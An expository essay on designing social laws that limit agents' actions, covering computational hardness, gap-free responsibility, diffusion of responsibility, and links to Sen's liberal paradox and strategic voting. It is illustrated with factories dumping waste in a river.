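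Finding a minimum law is NP-hard, so a polynomial-time method for it would give one for every problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check in polynomial time. Richard Karp proved in 1972 that vertex cover is NP-complete. To show that finding a minimum law is just as hard, Shi and Naumov turn any hypergraph with at most k vertices per edge into a game with k agents. All the agents share one set of actions, and each edge becomes a prohibited profile.

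Finding a nearly minimum law is also hard. In a game with n agents, polynomial-time algorithms can find a useful law with at most n times the minimum number of bans. But for n ≥ 2 and any constant ε > 0, guaranteeing a factor of n − ε is NP-hard. So the crude method that banned all dumping on the river has nearly the best guarantee possible for games in general.

But the proof relies on agents sharing actions. If every action belongs to only one agent, as on the river, a method due to László Lovász gets within a factor of n/2 of the minimum. For two agents, such as the crane and the forklift, it finds the exact minimum.

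NP-hardness is also about the worst cases, and the river example can be solved by hand in a minute. An authority normally writes its law before the agents start work, so a slow search may be acceptable. Shoham and Tennenholtz made this point about their own NP-completeness result for social laws.

Finding the least restrictive law is harder when agents have goals. In the model that Fitoussi and Tennenholtz use, it is NP-hard even to decide whether the authority can drop one particular ban. Suppose the law forbids robot 2 to do d, and that doing d would leave robot 1 stuck in surroundings that might behave in any of several ways. The authority can lift the ban only if robot 1 has a plan that reaches its goal in all of these cases, and deciding whether such a plan exists is itself hard.

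Simple laws, which permit an agent the same actions in every state, are no easier to design. With two agents and one goal each, deciding whether a useful simple law exists is NP-hard. Fitoussi and Tennenholtz find easier special cases. In one, each agent only needs to be able to carry out one given plan, and a polynomial-time algorithm produces a minimal law. The algorithm follows the plans step by step and bans an action only where that action would disrupt the other agent's plan.

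### What the Unique Games Conjecture adds

Shi and Naumov took the n − ε bound from a 2008 theorem by Subhash Khot and Oded Regev. The proof of that theorem relies on the Unique Games Conjecture, which Khot proposed in 2002.

A unique game, in this sense, is a puzzle with many variables and a fixed set of values that each can take. Each constraint links two variables, and for each value of one, exactly one value of the other satisfies the constraint. If some assignment satisfies all the constraints, it is easy to find one by trying each value for one variable and following the consequences. The conjecture is about puzzles in which even the best assignment may violate a small fraction of the constraints. *On the Hardness of 4-to-1 Games with Perfect Completeness* (Fei, Minzer and Wang, 2026) states it this way: for every ε > 0, there is a number of possible values for which it is NP-hard to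 distinguish puzzles in which some assignment satisfies at least 1 − ε of the constraints from puzzles in which no assignment satisfies more than ε of them.

The conjecture is now a theorem. Its proof was among the hundreds of AI-generated results that OpenAI released on 6 October 2026, and it came with a certificate in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step (Aaronson, 2026, *The Mathocalypse*). *What the Machine Invented* (Xie, 2026) reports that the Lean version has 475 files and covers the full statement of the conjecture.

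Khot and Regev's theorem therefore no longer depends on an assumption, and neither does Shi and Naumov's bound. This makes the most difference for two agents who share actions. As Fei and colleagues explain, earlier NP-hardness proofs for ordinary graphs that didn't use the conjecture reached only √2 − ε, or about 1.41, so somebody might still have found a fast algorithm that always came within 1.5 times the minimum. Now guaranteeing any constant factor below 2 is known to be NP-hard. For three or more agents the gap was smaller, because Irit Dinur and colleagues had already proved a bound of n − 1 − ε without the conjecture in 2005.

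All of these results matter only if P does not equal NP, which is still an open question. If P equalled NP, polynomial-time algorithms could find exact minimum laws.

### When the list is too long to write

Even the easy checks are easy only relative to the length of the list, which can be too long to write out in practice. Thirty factories that each choose one of three days have 3³⁰ profiles, about 206 trillion. If the river can absorb 20 dumpings a day, more than 27 billion of these profiles kill the fish.

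It doesn't have to, because "no more than 20 factories on any day" describes the same harm. As long as every factory keeps a lawful day, a law is useful if and only if it allows at most 20 factories to dump on each day. The government can check this by counting the permitted factories three times.

A short description doesn't always make the check easy. Suppose each agent chooses yes or no, and a logical formula specifies which combinations are harmful. To find out whether any bans are needed, the authority must determine whether some combination of choices makes the formula true. This is the satisfiability problem, which is NP-complete. The cap on the river is easy to work with because only the number of factories matters.

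Ågotnes and colleagues also describe the authority's objective with a formula, in a logic for statements about what can or must happen over time. Checking whether a law meets the objective takes time polynomial in the size of a graph that lists every state of the system. If each of 30 robots can be in any of ten places, that graph may need 10³⁰ states.

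## Laws that leave room for agreement but always leave someone responsible

Under L1, factory c may never dump on day 3, even in a cycle when factory a is willing to use another day. L2 drops that ban. Factory c can then use day 3 whenever one of the others agrees not to, but if they fail to agree, all three may lawfully dump that day and kill the fish. Shi and Naumov think a looser law like this can still be acceptable, provided that some factory is responsible whenever the fish die.

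### Two ways to be responsible

An agent is legally responsible for a prohibited outcome if it took a banned action. When nobody took a banned action, an agent is counterfactually responsible if it had a safe action, meaning a lawful action that would have prevented the outcome whatever the others lawfully did. A law is gap-free if every combination of actions that leads to a prohibited outcome leaves at least one agent responsible in one of these ways.

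The name comes from "responsibility gap", a term for harms that no single agent is responsible for. Some writers use it for harms caused by children, animals or AI systems, which may be unable to bear responsibility. Here the rules of the game create the gap, so it can appear even when every agent is a competent adult.

**A law is gap-free if and only if it is useful or gives at least one agent a safe action in the law-imposed game.**

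Suppose a law is gap-free but not useful. Then some prohibited profile contains no banned action. Some agent is responsible for it, and since nobody broke the law, that agent must have had a safe action.

Conversely, suppose a law is useful or gives some agent a safe action, and take any prohibited profile. If the profile contains a banned action, whoever took that action is legally responsible. If it doesn't, the harm occurred although everyone obeyed, so the law isn't useful and some agent must have a safe action. That agent can't have taken it, because the harm occurred, so it is counterfactually responsible.

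One safe action belonging to one agent is therefore enough for the whole game.

### One ban instead of three

This makes it possible to loosen L2 further. The law L3 = {a1} bans only one action, dumping by factory a on day 1. Factories b and c can each save the fish by dumping that day, because factory a can't lawfully join them. Factory a has no safe action, since the others may dump on the same day it does, whether that is day 2 or day 3. Without the ban, no factory would have a safe action, so the law would no longer be gap-free.

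The last three columns of the table show who is responsible if all the factories dump on the same day.

| Law | Banned actions | Lawful profiles that kill the fish | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No law | none | 3 of 27 | nobody | nobody | nobody |
| L3 | a1 | 2 of 18 | a | b and c | b and c |
| L2 | a1, b2 | 1 of 12 | a | b | a, b and c |
| L1 | a1, b2, c3 | 0 of 8 | a | b | c |

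Under L1, everyone in the table is a lawbreaker. Under L3, factory a is legally responsible for a disaster on day 1, while b and c are counterfactually responsible for one on day 2 or day 3. Under L2, a is legally responsible on day 1 and b on day 2. For day 3, Shi and Naumov name only factory c, but by their definition all three factories are responsible, since each has a safe day under L2.

If all three dump on day 1 under L3, factories b and c are not responsible, because they took the action that would have been safe if every factory had obeyed the law. Either could have saved the fish by choosing another day, but only by guessing that a would break the law.

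A gap-free law that isn't useful guarantees that somebody has a safe action and that somebody is responsible if the harm occurs, but not that the harm won't occur. Under L2 and L3, whether the fish live depends on what the factories want and how they choose.

The freedom the authority gains in return depends on the game. For the three factories, it can drop two of the three bans. For the 30 factories from the previous section, on a river that can absorb 20 dumpings a day, a useful law needs 30 bans and a gap-free law still needs 28, if each factory must keep a lawful day. For factory a to be able to save the fish alone by dumping on day 1, the law must stop the other 29 from overloading the river. It can allow at most 19 of them to dump on day 1 and at most 20 on each of the other days, which takes 10 + 9 + 9 = 28 bans. One agent can rule out a harm only if the others can't lawfully cause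 it without that agent's help, and ensuring this in a large group usually takes many bans.

### Finding a short gap-free law

An authority with a complete list of the prohibited profiles can quickly check whether a law is gap-free. It first tests whether the law is useful. If it isn't, the authority looks for a safe action among the agents' lawful ones.

Finding a gap-free law with as few bans as possible is NP-hard. Shi and Naumov prove that, for n ≥ 3 agents and any constant ε > 0, it is NP-hard even to loosen an existing law into a gap-free one with at most n − 1 − ε times the minimum number of bans. They derive this from the bound for useful laws, so it also depended on the Unique Games Conjecture until that became a theorem.

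The proof takes a game in which it is hard to find a short useful law and adds one agent, who has two actions, p and q. The original agents get q as well. The new game has three sorts of prohibited profile:

- an old prohibited profile, with the new agent taking p
- one original agent taking any of its old actions, with everyone else taking q
- everyone taking q

A law that bans only old actions can't make q safe, because everyone may lawfully take q together. It can't make a lawful old action safe either, because everyone else may lawfully respond with q. Only p can be safe, and it is safe exactly when the law bans at least one action in every old prohibited profile. So the law is gap-free in the new game if and only if it is useful in the old one, and a good method for finding short gap-free laws would also find short useful laws. The bound is n − 1 − ε rather than n − ε because the new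 game has one more agent than the old one.

To find a reasonably short gap-free law, the authority can try each action as the safe one. Suppose it tries b1, factory b dumping on day 1. The only prohibited profile containing b1 is (a1, b1, c1), so banning a1 or c1 is enough. In general, the authority lists the prohibited profiles that contain the candidate action, deletes that action from each, and looks for a small vertex cover of what remains. It repeats this for every agent and action and keeps the shortest law it finds.

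Shi and Naumov state that the result is at most n times the minimum, but the guarantee is slightly better. Deleting the candidate action leaves at most n − 1 actions in each profile, so the usual approximation for vertex covers comes within a factor of n − 1. Given the hardness result, no polynomial-time method can guarantee a smaller constant factor unless P = NP.

### When someone must be responsible for every decision

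L3 makes somebody responsible if the fish die, but nobody needs to be responsible if they live. With some decisions, though, either answer could be a mistake. In *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making*, Naumov and Tao (2025) study procedures that end in Yes or No and ask when somebody is responsible whichever the result. A procedure may take several steps. The agents act simultaneously at each step, and everyone knows what happened at earlier ones. An agent is responsible for a result if, at some step, it could have guaranteed the opposite result whatever the others did.

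The first example is the rule for launching American Minuteman II missiles. The President must authorise the launch, and then two officers must turn their keys at the same moment. The keys are 12 feet apart, so one officer can't turn both. If the missiles are launched, all three people are responsible, since any of them could have stopped it.

Now suppose the country is under nuclear attack and the President decides not to retaliate. The President couldn't have guaranteed a launch, because an officer might have refused to turn a key. Neither officer could have guaranteed one, so nobody is responsible for the failure to launch.

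A dean who has to make an unpopular decision can say Yes, say No or hand the matter to a committee of three, which votes by secret ballot. No committee member is ever responsible, because a single vote can't guarantee a majority for either side. The dean is responsible for every result, including the committee's, because the dean could have decided the opposite at the start.

Naumov and Tao call an agent a dictator at a given point if it can force either outcome, Yes or No, from there. A procedure is an elected dictatorship if every possible course of events includes a point where some agent is a dictator. The dictator need not be chosen by a vote, and different courses of events may have different dictators. They prove that, when everyone can see what has happened so far, a procedure has no responsibility gap if and only if it is an elected dictatorship.

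Suppose there is only one step, both results are possible, and someone is always responsible. Then when the result is Yes, some agent x could have forced No, and when it is No, some agent y could have forced Yes. If x and y were different agents, they could both do so at once, since everyone acts at the same time. The result would then have to be both Yes and No, which is impossible. So x and y are the same agent, and that agent is a dictator.

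For longer procedures, the argument starts at the first point in some course of events where anyone can force a result. Suppose that agent x can force Yes there but not No. The procedure can then continue so that x can always force Yes and never No, until it ends in Yes. As before, nobody else can force No while x can force Yes. Anyone responsible for this Yes must therefore have been able to force No before that first point, when nobody could force anything. So if the procedure has no gap, x must also be able to force No at that first point.

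Having a dictator on some paths isn't enough to ensure that someone is always responsible. In a two-member senate where the Vice President breaks ties, the Vice President is responsible whenever the senators disagree, but nobody is responsible when they agree, because either senator could only have produced a tie by voting differently.

The theorem also depends on there being only two possible results. Naumov and Tao found a procedure with a third result, such as Maybe, that has no gap and no dictator. In a simple procedure of this kind, one person shortlists two of three candidates and another appoints one of them. The second person can keep out any given candidate, and so is always responsible for the appointment, but can't appoint a candidate whom the first leaves off the list.

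### Why gap-free laws don't need a dictator

No factory is a dictator under L3. Factories b and c can each guarantee that the fish live, but nobody can guarantee that they die. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because a gap-free law only has to make somebody responsible for the prohibited outcomes. If the law also had to make somebody responsible for the fish surviving, some factory would need the power to kill them.

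If an unauthorised or mistaken launch is the only harm, the missile rule is gap-free without any law, because each of the three people can prevent such a launch. The rule has a gap only if failing to launch also counts as a harm.

Breaking the law also makes an agent responsible under a gap-free law, but not in the theorem about Yes-or-No procedures. Suppose that failing to retaliate is the prohibited outcome and that the law forbids officers to ignore a launch order. An officer who ignores one is legally responsible. If both officers would have obeyed but the President never gives the order, the President is counterfactually responsible, because giving it would have been a safe action.

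That law fills the gap but makes the President a dictator in the law-imposed game. As long as the officers obey, the President can now force a launch as well as prevent one. The one-step argument applies to lawful actions just as it does to actions in general. If both results remain lawfully possible, and the law must make a law-abiding agent responsible for each, it has to give one agent control over both.

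### A safe action that the agent can't identify

In 2017, a tied election for a county council seat in Northumberland, England, was settled by drawing straws. Suppose Alice holds two straws and Bob wins the seat if he draws the right one. Bob has an action that would win him the seat, but if he draws the wrong straw, it seems absurd to hold him responsible for losing just because he could have drawn the other.

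Naumov and Tao therefore require that the agent know how to guarantee the opposite result. Roughly, the same plan has to work in all the situations the agent can't tell apart. Bob can't tell whether the winning straw is on the left or the right, and neither choice wins in both cases, so he isn't responsible.

A similar problem can arise on the river. Suppose the authority bars factory a from dumping on one of the three days but tells only a which day. That day is safe for b and c, but they don't know which day it is. If all three factories lawfully dump on the same day and kill the fish, b and c are responsible by Shi and Naumov's definition. With the added requirement of knowledge, neither is responsible. The authority could close this gap by publishing the ban, without changing what anyone may do.

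Once knowledge matters, elected dictatorships are no longer exactly the procedures without gaps. If every course of events passes through a point where somebody knows how to force Yes and also knows how to force No, there is no gap. But a procedure can also avoid gaps under a slightly weaker condition. Naumov and Tao show that somebody must know how to force one result and have some way of forcing the other, perhaps without knowing what that way is.

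This weaker condition isn't enough. Suppose Bob can also concede the seat without drawing. He then knows how to lose, and one of the straws would let him win, so he meets the condition. But if he draws the wrong straw, nobody knew how to get him elected, and nobody is responsible for his defeat.

### When several agents are responsible

Gap-free laws can make too many agents responsible as well as too few. Under L3, factories b and c are both responsible if the fish die on day 2 or day 3. Each may dump on day 3, hoping the other will retreat to day 1, and afterwards each can blame the other. Researchers call this diffusion of responsibility and associate it with the bystander effect, in which people who see something bad happening leave it to others to intervene.

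In the river game, one more ban solves most of the problem. The law {a1, b1} reserves day 1 for factory c. Only c then has a safe action, so c alone is responsible for any disaster in which everyone obeys the law. If all three dump on day 1, both a and b are responsible, but only because both broke the law. L2 also has two bans, but under it all three factories are responsible for a disaster on day 3. Clear accountability therefore depends on which actions the law bans as well as how many.

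Diffusion is harder to avoid for decisions in general. Naumov and Tao (2025), in *Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making*, consider procedures in which agents act one at a time and see all earlier moves. They prove that if no result ever has more than one responsible agent, the procedure must be an elected dictatorship, however many results are possible. If there are only two agents, one of them must be a dictator from the start, because the two are in effect racing to become dictator first, and one player can always force a win in such a game.

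The converse is false, because responsibility can be diffused even when there is a dictator. If the US Congress passes a bill, the President vetoes it and Congress then fails to override the veto, both are responsible for the bill's failure. Yet Congress, treated as a single agent, was a dictator at the start, since it could have either rejected the bill or ensured that it passed, overriding a veto if necessary. Voting by secret ballot can avoid diffusion without a dictator, but it tends to leave nobody responsible, and it falls outside the theorem because everyone votes at once.

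Changing the order in which agents act can sometimes remove a responsibility gap without banning anything. *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (Jiang and Naumov, 2025) gives an example in which Ann, Bob and Charles enter a salsa competition. Each picks a red, white or blue costume, and the judges disqualify the team unless Ann matches at least one of the men. If they choose separately and all the colours differ, nobody is responsible. If Ann chooses first and the men know her choice, either man could have matched her, so both are responsible for a disqualification. If Ann chooses last, only she is responsible.

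The factories could do something similar by announcing their days in the order a, b, c. Factory b could save the fish by avoiding a's day, and c could save them by not joining a and b if they had chosen the same day. So b and c would be responsible for any disaster, as they are on days 2 and 3 under L3, but no bans would be needed. If a and b instead committed to their days without seeing each other's choice, only c would be responsible.

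Having agents decide in order doesn't always leave someone responsible. In many US states, a prisoner on death row receives clemency only if both a board and the governor support it. If the board decides first and refuses, the governor can't grant clemency, and the board couldn't have guaranteed it because the governor might have refused too, so neither is responsible. If the governor decides first, the same problem arises when the governor refuses.

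Jiang and Naumov also show how hard it is to check for gaps and diffusion when agents act in a fixed order and a logical formula specifies the harm. A problem in NP has the form "is there a y such that …?" Checking for diffusion is as hard as any problem in Π₂, the class of problems of the form "is there, for every x, a y such that …?" Checking for gaps is harder, because the authority must determine whether, for every harmful profile, some agent had an action that would have prevented the harm whatever the later agents did. This adds another "for every" at the end and makes the problem Π₃-complete. Surprisingly, checking that a procedure has neither gaps nor diffusion is only Π₂-complete, so it is apparently easier than checking for gaps alone.

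### Is the power to prevent harm enough for blame?

Pavel Naumov's uncle once braked at a yellow light, and a lorry hit him from behind. The collision broke his neck, though he recovered. In Jiang and Naumov's analysis, the lorry was too heavy to stop in time, so its driver couldn't have prevented the collision at that point. The uncle could have prevented it by driving on, so only he is counterfactually responsible for it.

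Most people would find that verdict perverse. The definition leaves out what the agent would have lost by acting safely, whether it was reasonable to expect the agent to do so, and who created the danger. Under it, a factory that could have saved the fish only by going bankrupt is as responsible as one that neglected to check the calendar.

The power to prevent harm may not be necessary for blame either. The definition rests on the principle that people are morally responsible for what they have done only if they could have done otherwise. All these papers cite the philosopher Harry Frankfurt for the principle, but he formulated it in 1969 to argue that it was false. Suppose a factory manager doesn't care about the fish and opens a valve on day 3, unaware that the valve was about to fail and release the waste anyway. The manager couldn't have kept the waste out of the river, but many people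 would still blame the manager for what happened.

Shi and Naumov's definition handles the yellow light better than this suggests, because it counts only lawful alternatives. If the law requires drivers to brake at a yellow light, the uncle had no lawful way to prevent the collision and isn't responsible. The lorry driver had none either, so the law isn't gap-free. The right repair is therefore to ban lorries from following so closely that they can't stop.

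Legal responsibility has its own problems. An agent can be legally responsible without having had any choice. The law {a1, a2, a3} forbids factory a to dump at all, so a is legally responsible whenever the fish die, although it has to dump on some day. An agent can also be legally responsible when breaking the law made no difference to the outcome. Suppose the authority closes a bridge to everyone because lorries would bring it down. If a lorry and a car both ignore the ban and the bridge collapses, both drivers are legally responsible for the collapse.

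Gap-free laws can still be useful despite these cases. An authority can use the definitions to decide whom to question first, then consider costs, knowledge and contribution before it blames or punishes anyone. But it can't treat a gap-free law as proof that somebody will deserve punishment whenever the harm occurs.

Other definitions of responsibility give different answers. Under one, agents are responsible if their own action guaranteed the harm. A clemency board that refuses a petition guarantees the execution, so it is responsible under this definition even though it couldn't have guaranteed the opposite. The same is true of a President who fails to order a launch.

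Hein Duijf and Frederik Van De Putte (2022) base responsibility on whether agents made their best effort. They study groups whose members all judge the options at once on fixed criteria, and identify exactly which of these decision rules have no gap. Naumov and Tao point out that this answer doesn't involve dictators. Matthew Braham and Martin van Hees (2018) study similar groups using another definition that allows for probabilities. They find that a rule without gaps must be a dictatorship unless it permits "fragmentation", which Jiang and Naumov explain as different people being responsible for different aspects of the result. Naumov and Tao conclude that anyone who wants a Yes-or-No procedure with neither gaps nor dictators will have to look for another form of responsibility.

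## Rights, vetoes and the choice of what to prohibit

Under L3, which bars only factory a from dumping on day 1, factory b can save the fish by dumping on that day. The law in effect gives b a veto over the fish dying. In 1982, Hervé Moulin and Bezalel Peleg developed a general concept for such powers in social choice theory, the study of how groups reach decisions. An agent is effective for a set of outcomes if it has an action that guarantees an outcome in that set, whatever the others do.

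Groups can be effective too. *Beyond Ability* (2026) gives the usual definition, under which a group C is effective for a set X if its members have a combination of actions that leads to an outcome in X whatever everyone else does. An effectivity function lists, for each group, all the sets it is effective for.

A safe action is one that makes its agent effective for the set of non-prohibited outcomes. Without a law, no factory on the river has this power alone, but any two have it together. For example, if a and b choose different days, the fish live whatever c does. L3 removes one of factory a's options, which lets either b or c veto the prohibited outcome alone.

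Giving one agent a veto also limits what all the others can do together. *Algebraic Properties of Stochastic Effectivity Functions* (2014) describes this constraint in Moulin's theory of voting. If one group can force the outcome into a certain set, everyone else combined must not be able to force it outside that set, or the two could force contradictory results. But sometimes neither side can force the result it wants. Without a law, c can't guarantee that the fish live, and a and b can't guarantee that they die, because c might avoid the day they choose. Under L3, c can guarantee that the fish live, as long as a obeys.

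### Sen's liberal paradox

Many individual rights are vetoes over personal matters, such as what one reads or which side one sleeps on. In *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (1970), the economist Amartya Sen proved that even a very small amount of such power can conflict with what everybody wants.

In Sen's example, there is one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover* and two possible readers, Lewd and Prude. Lewd would most like Prude to read it, would next prefer to read it himself, and thinks it a waste if nobody does. Prude would most like nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than let Lewd have it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* sets out four conditions on a rule for ranking the outcomes from society's point of view:

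1. Universal domain. The rule must work for any preferences the individuals may have, including these.
2. The weak Pareto principle. If everyone strictly prefers one outcome to another, the rule ranks it higher.
3. Minimal liberalism. At least two people are each decisive over at least one pair of outcomes, meaning that the rule ranks the pair as that person does, whatever anybody else prefers.
4. Acyclicity. The ranking never goes round in a circle.

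If Lewd is decisive between reading the book himself and nobody reading it, "Lewd reads" ranks above "nobody reads", because he prefers to read it. If Prude is decisive between reading it himself and nobody reading it, "nobody reads" ranks above "Prude reads", because he prefers that nobody does. But both men would rather have Prude read it than Lewd, so by the Pareto principle "Prude reads" ranks above "Lewd reads". These rankings form a cycle, so every outcome ranks below another. Sen proved that no rule meets all four conditions.

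People disagree about which condition to give up. Sen concluded that the Pareto principle is unacceptable as a universal rule. The legal scholars Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell drew nearly the opposite lesson from a related argument. They held that if respecting fairness or rights sometimes makes everyone worse off, that counts against fairness and rights. Others attribute the conflict to the preferences, since Lewd and Prude both care more about what the other reads than about their own reading. The circle can't arise if people are suitably tolerant, but an authority can't count on them to be.

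### Rights that people can waive

In 1974 the philosopher Allan Gibbard proposed keeping both rights and the Pareto principle by making rights alienable. Karni's *Collective Rationality, Unanimity and Liberal Ethics* describes the proposal as essentially a system that assigns outcomes to individuals and gives each an alienable right over the outcomes assigned to them.

Prude has a right to leave the book unread. If he uses it, Lewd will use his own right and read the book, which is the outcome Prude likes least. Prude does better to waive his right and read the book himself. Lewd has no reason to stop him, since both prefer this outcome to Lewd's reading it. Chang (2000), in *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare*, defends this solution and argues that it follows from familiar liberal principles, because a right exists for its holder's benefit and the holder may therefore give it up.

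I find nothing in the logic to fault here, one might say, but the bargain would be awkward in practice.

Somebody would have to check that Prude was reading the book and not just turning the pages, and a society that inspects private reading isn't obviously more liberal. More than one rule satisfies Gibbard's conditions, and Gardner (1980), in *Game-Theoretic Remarks on Gibbard's Libertarian Social Choice Functions*, argues that only one of them deserves a libertarian's approval.

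### Rights as permitted actions

Robert Nozick objected in 1974 to Sen's treatment of rights as part of how society ranks outcomes. He argued that rights let individuals settle certain features of the world, and that society chooses only among the possibilities that remain. Peter Gärdenfors (1981) and Gaertner, Pattanaik and Suzumura's *Individual Rights Revisited* (1992) developed this idea using game forms, which are games with the players' preferences left out. A right then consists of actions that its holder may take and actions that others may not take in response.

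Gaertner and his co-authors support this view with an example about shirts, which Pattanaik and Xu work through in *Conceptions of Individual Rights and Freedom in Welfare Economics* (2006). Two people each choose a white or a blue shirt without knowing the other's preferences. Their rankings are as follows, with the first person's shirt named first.

| | Best | Second | Third | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
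| Person 1 | white, white | blue, blue | white, blue | blue, white |
| Person 2 | white, blue | blue, white | white, white | blue, blue |

If each person cautiously avoids their worst outcome, both wear white. Person 2 would have preferred blue, given that person 1 is in white, and those two outcomes differ only in person 2's shirt. If person 2 is decisive over that pair in Sen's sense, society has violated person 2's right. Yet person 2 chose the shirt freely, so it is hard to see what person 2 could complain about.

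Now suppose that both are optimists and each aims for their best outcome, so person 1 wears white and person 2 wears blue. Their preferences are the same as before but the outcome is different, and nobody's rights are violated in either case. A rule that derives the outcome from preferences alone can't allow for this, but an account based on permitted actions can, because it doesn't depend on how people choose.

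Gibbard had found a related problem that arises from rights alone, without the Pareto principle. Suppose two people each have the right to decide how society ranks any two outcomes that differ only in their own shirt. One wants the shirts to match, and the other wants them to differ. Whatever they wear, one of them would rather change, so the social ranking forms a cycle. There is no contradiction if each person's right is only to choose their own shirt.

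But the conflict with the Pareto principle comes back. Suppose Lewd and Prude each have a copy of the book and decide for themselves whether to read it. Lewd gains 1 from reading it and 2 if Prude reads it, while Prude gains 1 from not reading it and 2 if Lewd doesn't. These payoffs fit the rankings in Sen's story.

| | Prude reads | Prude doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Lewd reads | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |
| Lewd doesn't | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |

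Reading is dominant for Lewd and not reading is dominant for Prude, so they get 1 each. Both would get 2 if Prude read and Lewd did not. Suzumura and Yoshihara (2008) point out in *On Initial Conferment of Individual Rights* that the people who proposed game forms never claimed to have removed this problem. Deb, Pattanaik and Razzolini (1997) worked out in *Game forms, rights, and the efficiency of social outcomes* which properties of a game form cause it under different notions of equilibrium.

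### The rights that a ban creates

A law in Shi and Naumov's sense resembles a right as Nozick and game-form accounts describe it. It permits some actions and bans others without referring to anyone's preferences, and it excludes some outcomes before the agents choose. So it has the same problem that one safe outcome can be worse for everyone than another.

L1, which bans a from day 1, b from day 2 and c from day 3, can do this to the factories. Suppose each factory is banned from the day it likes best. If each dumped on its favourite day, there would be only one dumping a day and the fish would be safe, but L1 makes every factory use a day it likes less. The law {a2, b3, c1} is just as short and protects the fish just as well, and it would let every factory dump on its favourite day. But a government that knows nothing about the factories' preferences has no reason to pick one law over the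 other.

Gibbard's idea suggests a partial repair. The government could add a rule that a harmless schedule replaces L1 for the cycle if all three factories sign it in advance. It would only have to check the schedule against its list of prohibited profiles, so it still wouldn't need to know what the factories want. The factories can waive only the restrictions on themselves, so the fish remain safe if everyone obeys, whether or not anybody signs. But the factories might fail to agree, since each could refuse to sign in the hope of getting a better day.

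Some rights are difficult to express as bans on actions. Pattanaik and Xu consider an employee who may practise either Hinduism or Islam, and an employer who learns which and can then fire the employee. Banning dismissal altogether would go too far, but permitting it could make the right to choose a religion worthless. The right forbids firing someone *because of* their religion. One solution is to ban two of the employer's strategies, "fire only a Hindu" and "fire only a Muslim", while permitting "fire in either case" and "fire in neither". But a court sees only the dismissal, not what the employer would have done if the employee had chosen the other religion.

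Checking whether anybody took a banned action isn't always enough to tell whether a right was violated, either. In another of Pattanaik and Xu's examples, a new law allows women to go out unescorted and forbids husbands to punish them for it. A wife stays at home, knowing that her husband would punish her anyway, so he never does. They think he has violated her right if she would have gone out without the threat, but not if she would have stayed at home regardless. Whether the same conduct counts as a violation can therefore depend on her preferences. This doesn't affect the guarantee that L1 gives the fish, which concerns only what the factories do, but it matters if a law is meant to give people a real choice.

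### Who chooses the prohibited outcomes?

Sen argued in 1992 that the game-form approach leaves open how a society decides which strategies to permit. In his view, the connection with social choice lies in how society makes that decision. Law design partly supports his view. L1 mentions only actions, but the government chose those actions by looking at which outcomes kill the fish.

Suzumura and Yoshihara illustrate the difficulty with a smoker and a non-smoker in a railway compartment. One set of rules allows the smoker to smoke and the non-smoker to leave. Another requires the smoker to get the non-smoker's permission. Suppose the smoker most wants to smoke alone and least wants to go without smoking, while the non-smoker most wants to sit in clean air but would rather leave than sit in smoke. In equilibrium, the smoker smokes alone under the first rules, and nobody smokes under the second.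 Both sets of rules give somebody a right, and neither result is better for both passengers, so the railway company has to decide whose claim matters more.

Suzumura and Yoshihara propose that society first choose the rules, by combining people's judgements about rules and outcomes taken together, and that people then play the resulting game. They identify conditions under which a democratic procedure can select rules that are both liberal and efficient. However, they assume that play will reach a Nash equilibrium, and an authority that bans actions to protect the fish does not need so strong an assumption.

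Shi and Naumov avoid the question of what to prohibit by taking the list of prohibited outcomes as given. This is reasonable in the fish example, because a biologist can measure what the river absorbs. For a ban on noise at night, the authority may have to ask people what disturbs them and how much they would mind a curfew.

The authority may not want to act on every preference people report. Chang discusses Bernard Williams's example of a majority so prejudiced that the mere presence of a small minority upsets them. If the authority added up complaints, it might prohibit the minority from living there. Chang would exclude racist and malicious preferences from the calculation. That seems right to many people, but it requires the authority to know why people want what they want, and it gives anyone with a malicious motive a reason to hide it.

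### When the authority has to ask

Even innocent preferences are hard to elicit. Suppose the government can afford to close one stretch of the river to dumping, and asks the factories to vote. Each names one stretch, and in a tie the government closes the upper one. Their true rankings are:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factory a | upper | middle | lower |
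| Factory b | middle | lower | upper |
| Factory c | lower | upper | middle |

If they vote honestly, each stretch gets one vote and the government breaks the tie by closing the upper one, which is b's last choice. If b votes for the lower stretch instead, that stretch wins by two votes to one, which b prefers. Changing the tie-break doesn't help. If ties went to the middle stretch, c would gain by voting for the upper one.

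The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem shows that this isn't a peculiarity of the voting rule. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy states it, no rule for choosing among options satisfies all of the following conditions:

- Universal domain: the rule accepts every possible combination of complete and consistent rankings.
- Resoluteness: it always selects exactly one winner.
- Range: at least three different options can win.
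- Non-dictatorship: there is no voter for whom the winner is always at least as good as every other option that can win.
- Strategy-proofness: no voter can ever obtain a winner that it strictly prefers by submitting a false ranking.

The theorem shows that opportunities to manipulate exist, but voters may not take them. Factory b has to know roughly how the others will vote. Finding the best false ballot is NP-hard under some voting rules, though it is easy under the simple vote above. Keith Dowding and Martin van Hees argue that some manipulation is harmless, such as voting for a compromise that one prefers to the likely winner. Factory b did this. Still, the government now believes that two factories most want to close the lower stretch, when only one does.

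None of this limits what the government can achieve by banning actions once it knows what to prevent. L1 is the same whatever the factories report, so they gain nothing by lying. In the theorem's terms, only one option can win, so the range condition fails.

Gibbard also proved a more general result about games, including votes. If a game has at least three possible outcomes and no dictator, then for some preferences at least one agent has no dominant strategy. The factories' game under L1 has eight possible outcomes and no dictator, so for some preferences a factory's best choice of day depends on what it expects the others to do. The government may then be unable to predict which outcome will occur, but L1 doesn't require it to make that prediction.

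If the government does have to ask, it can sometimes ask a narrower question. With only two options, such as whether to ban dumping at night, majority voting gives nobody a reason to lie. With several separate yes-or-no votes, factories have no reason to lie if each one's opinion on one ban doesn't depend on whether another passes. But suppose a factory would accept a ban on night dumping only if the government doesn't also ban dumping at weekends. Its best vote on one ban then depends on the result of the other vote.

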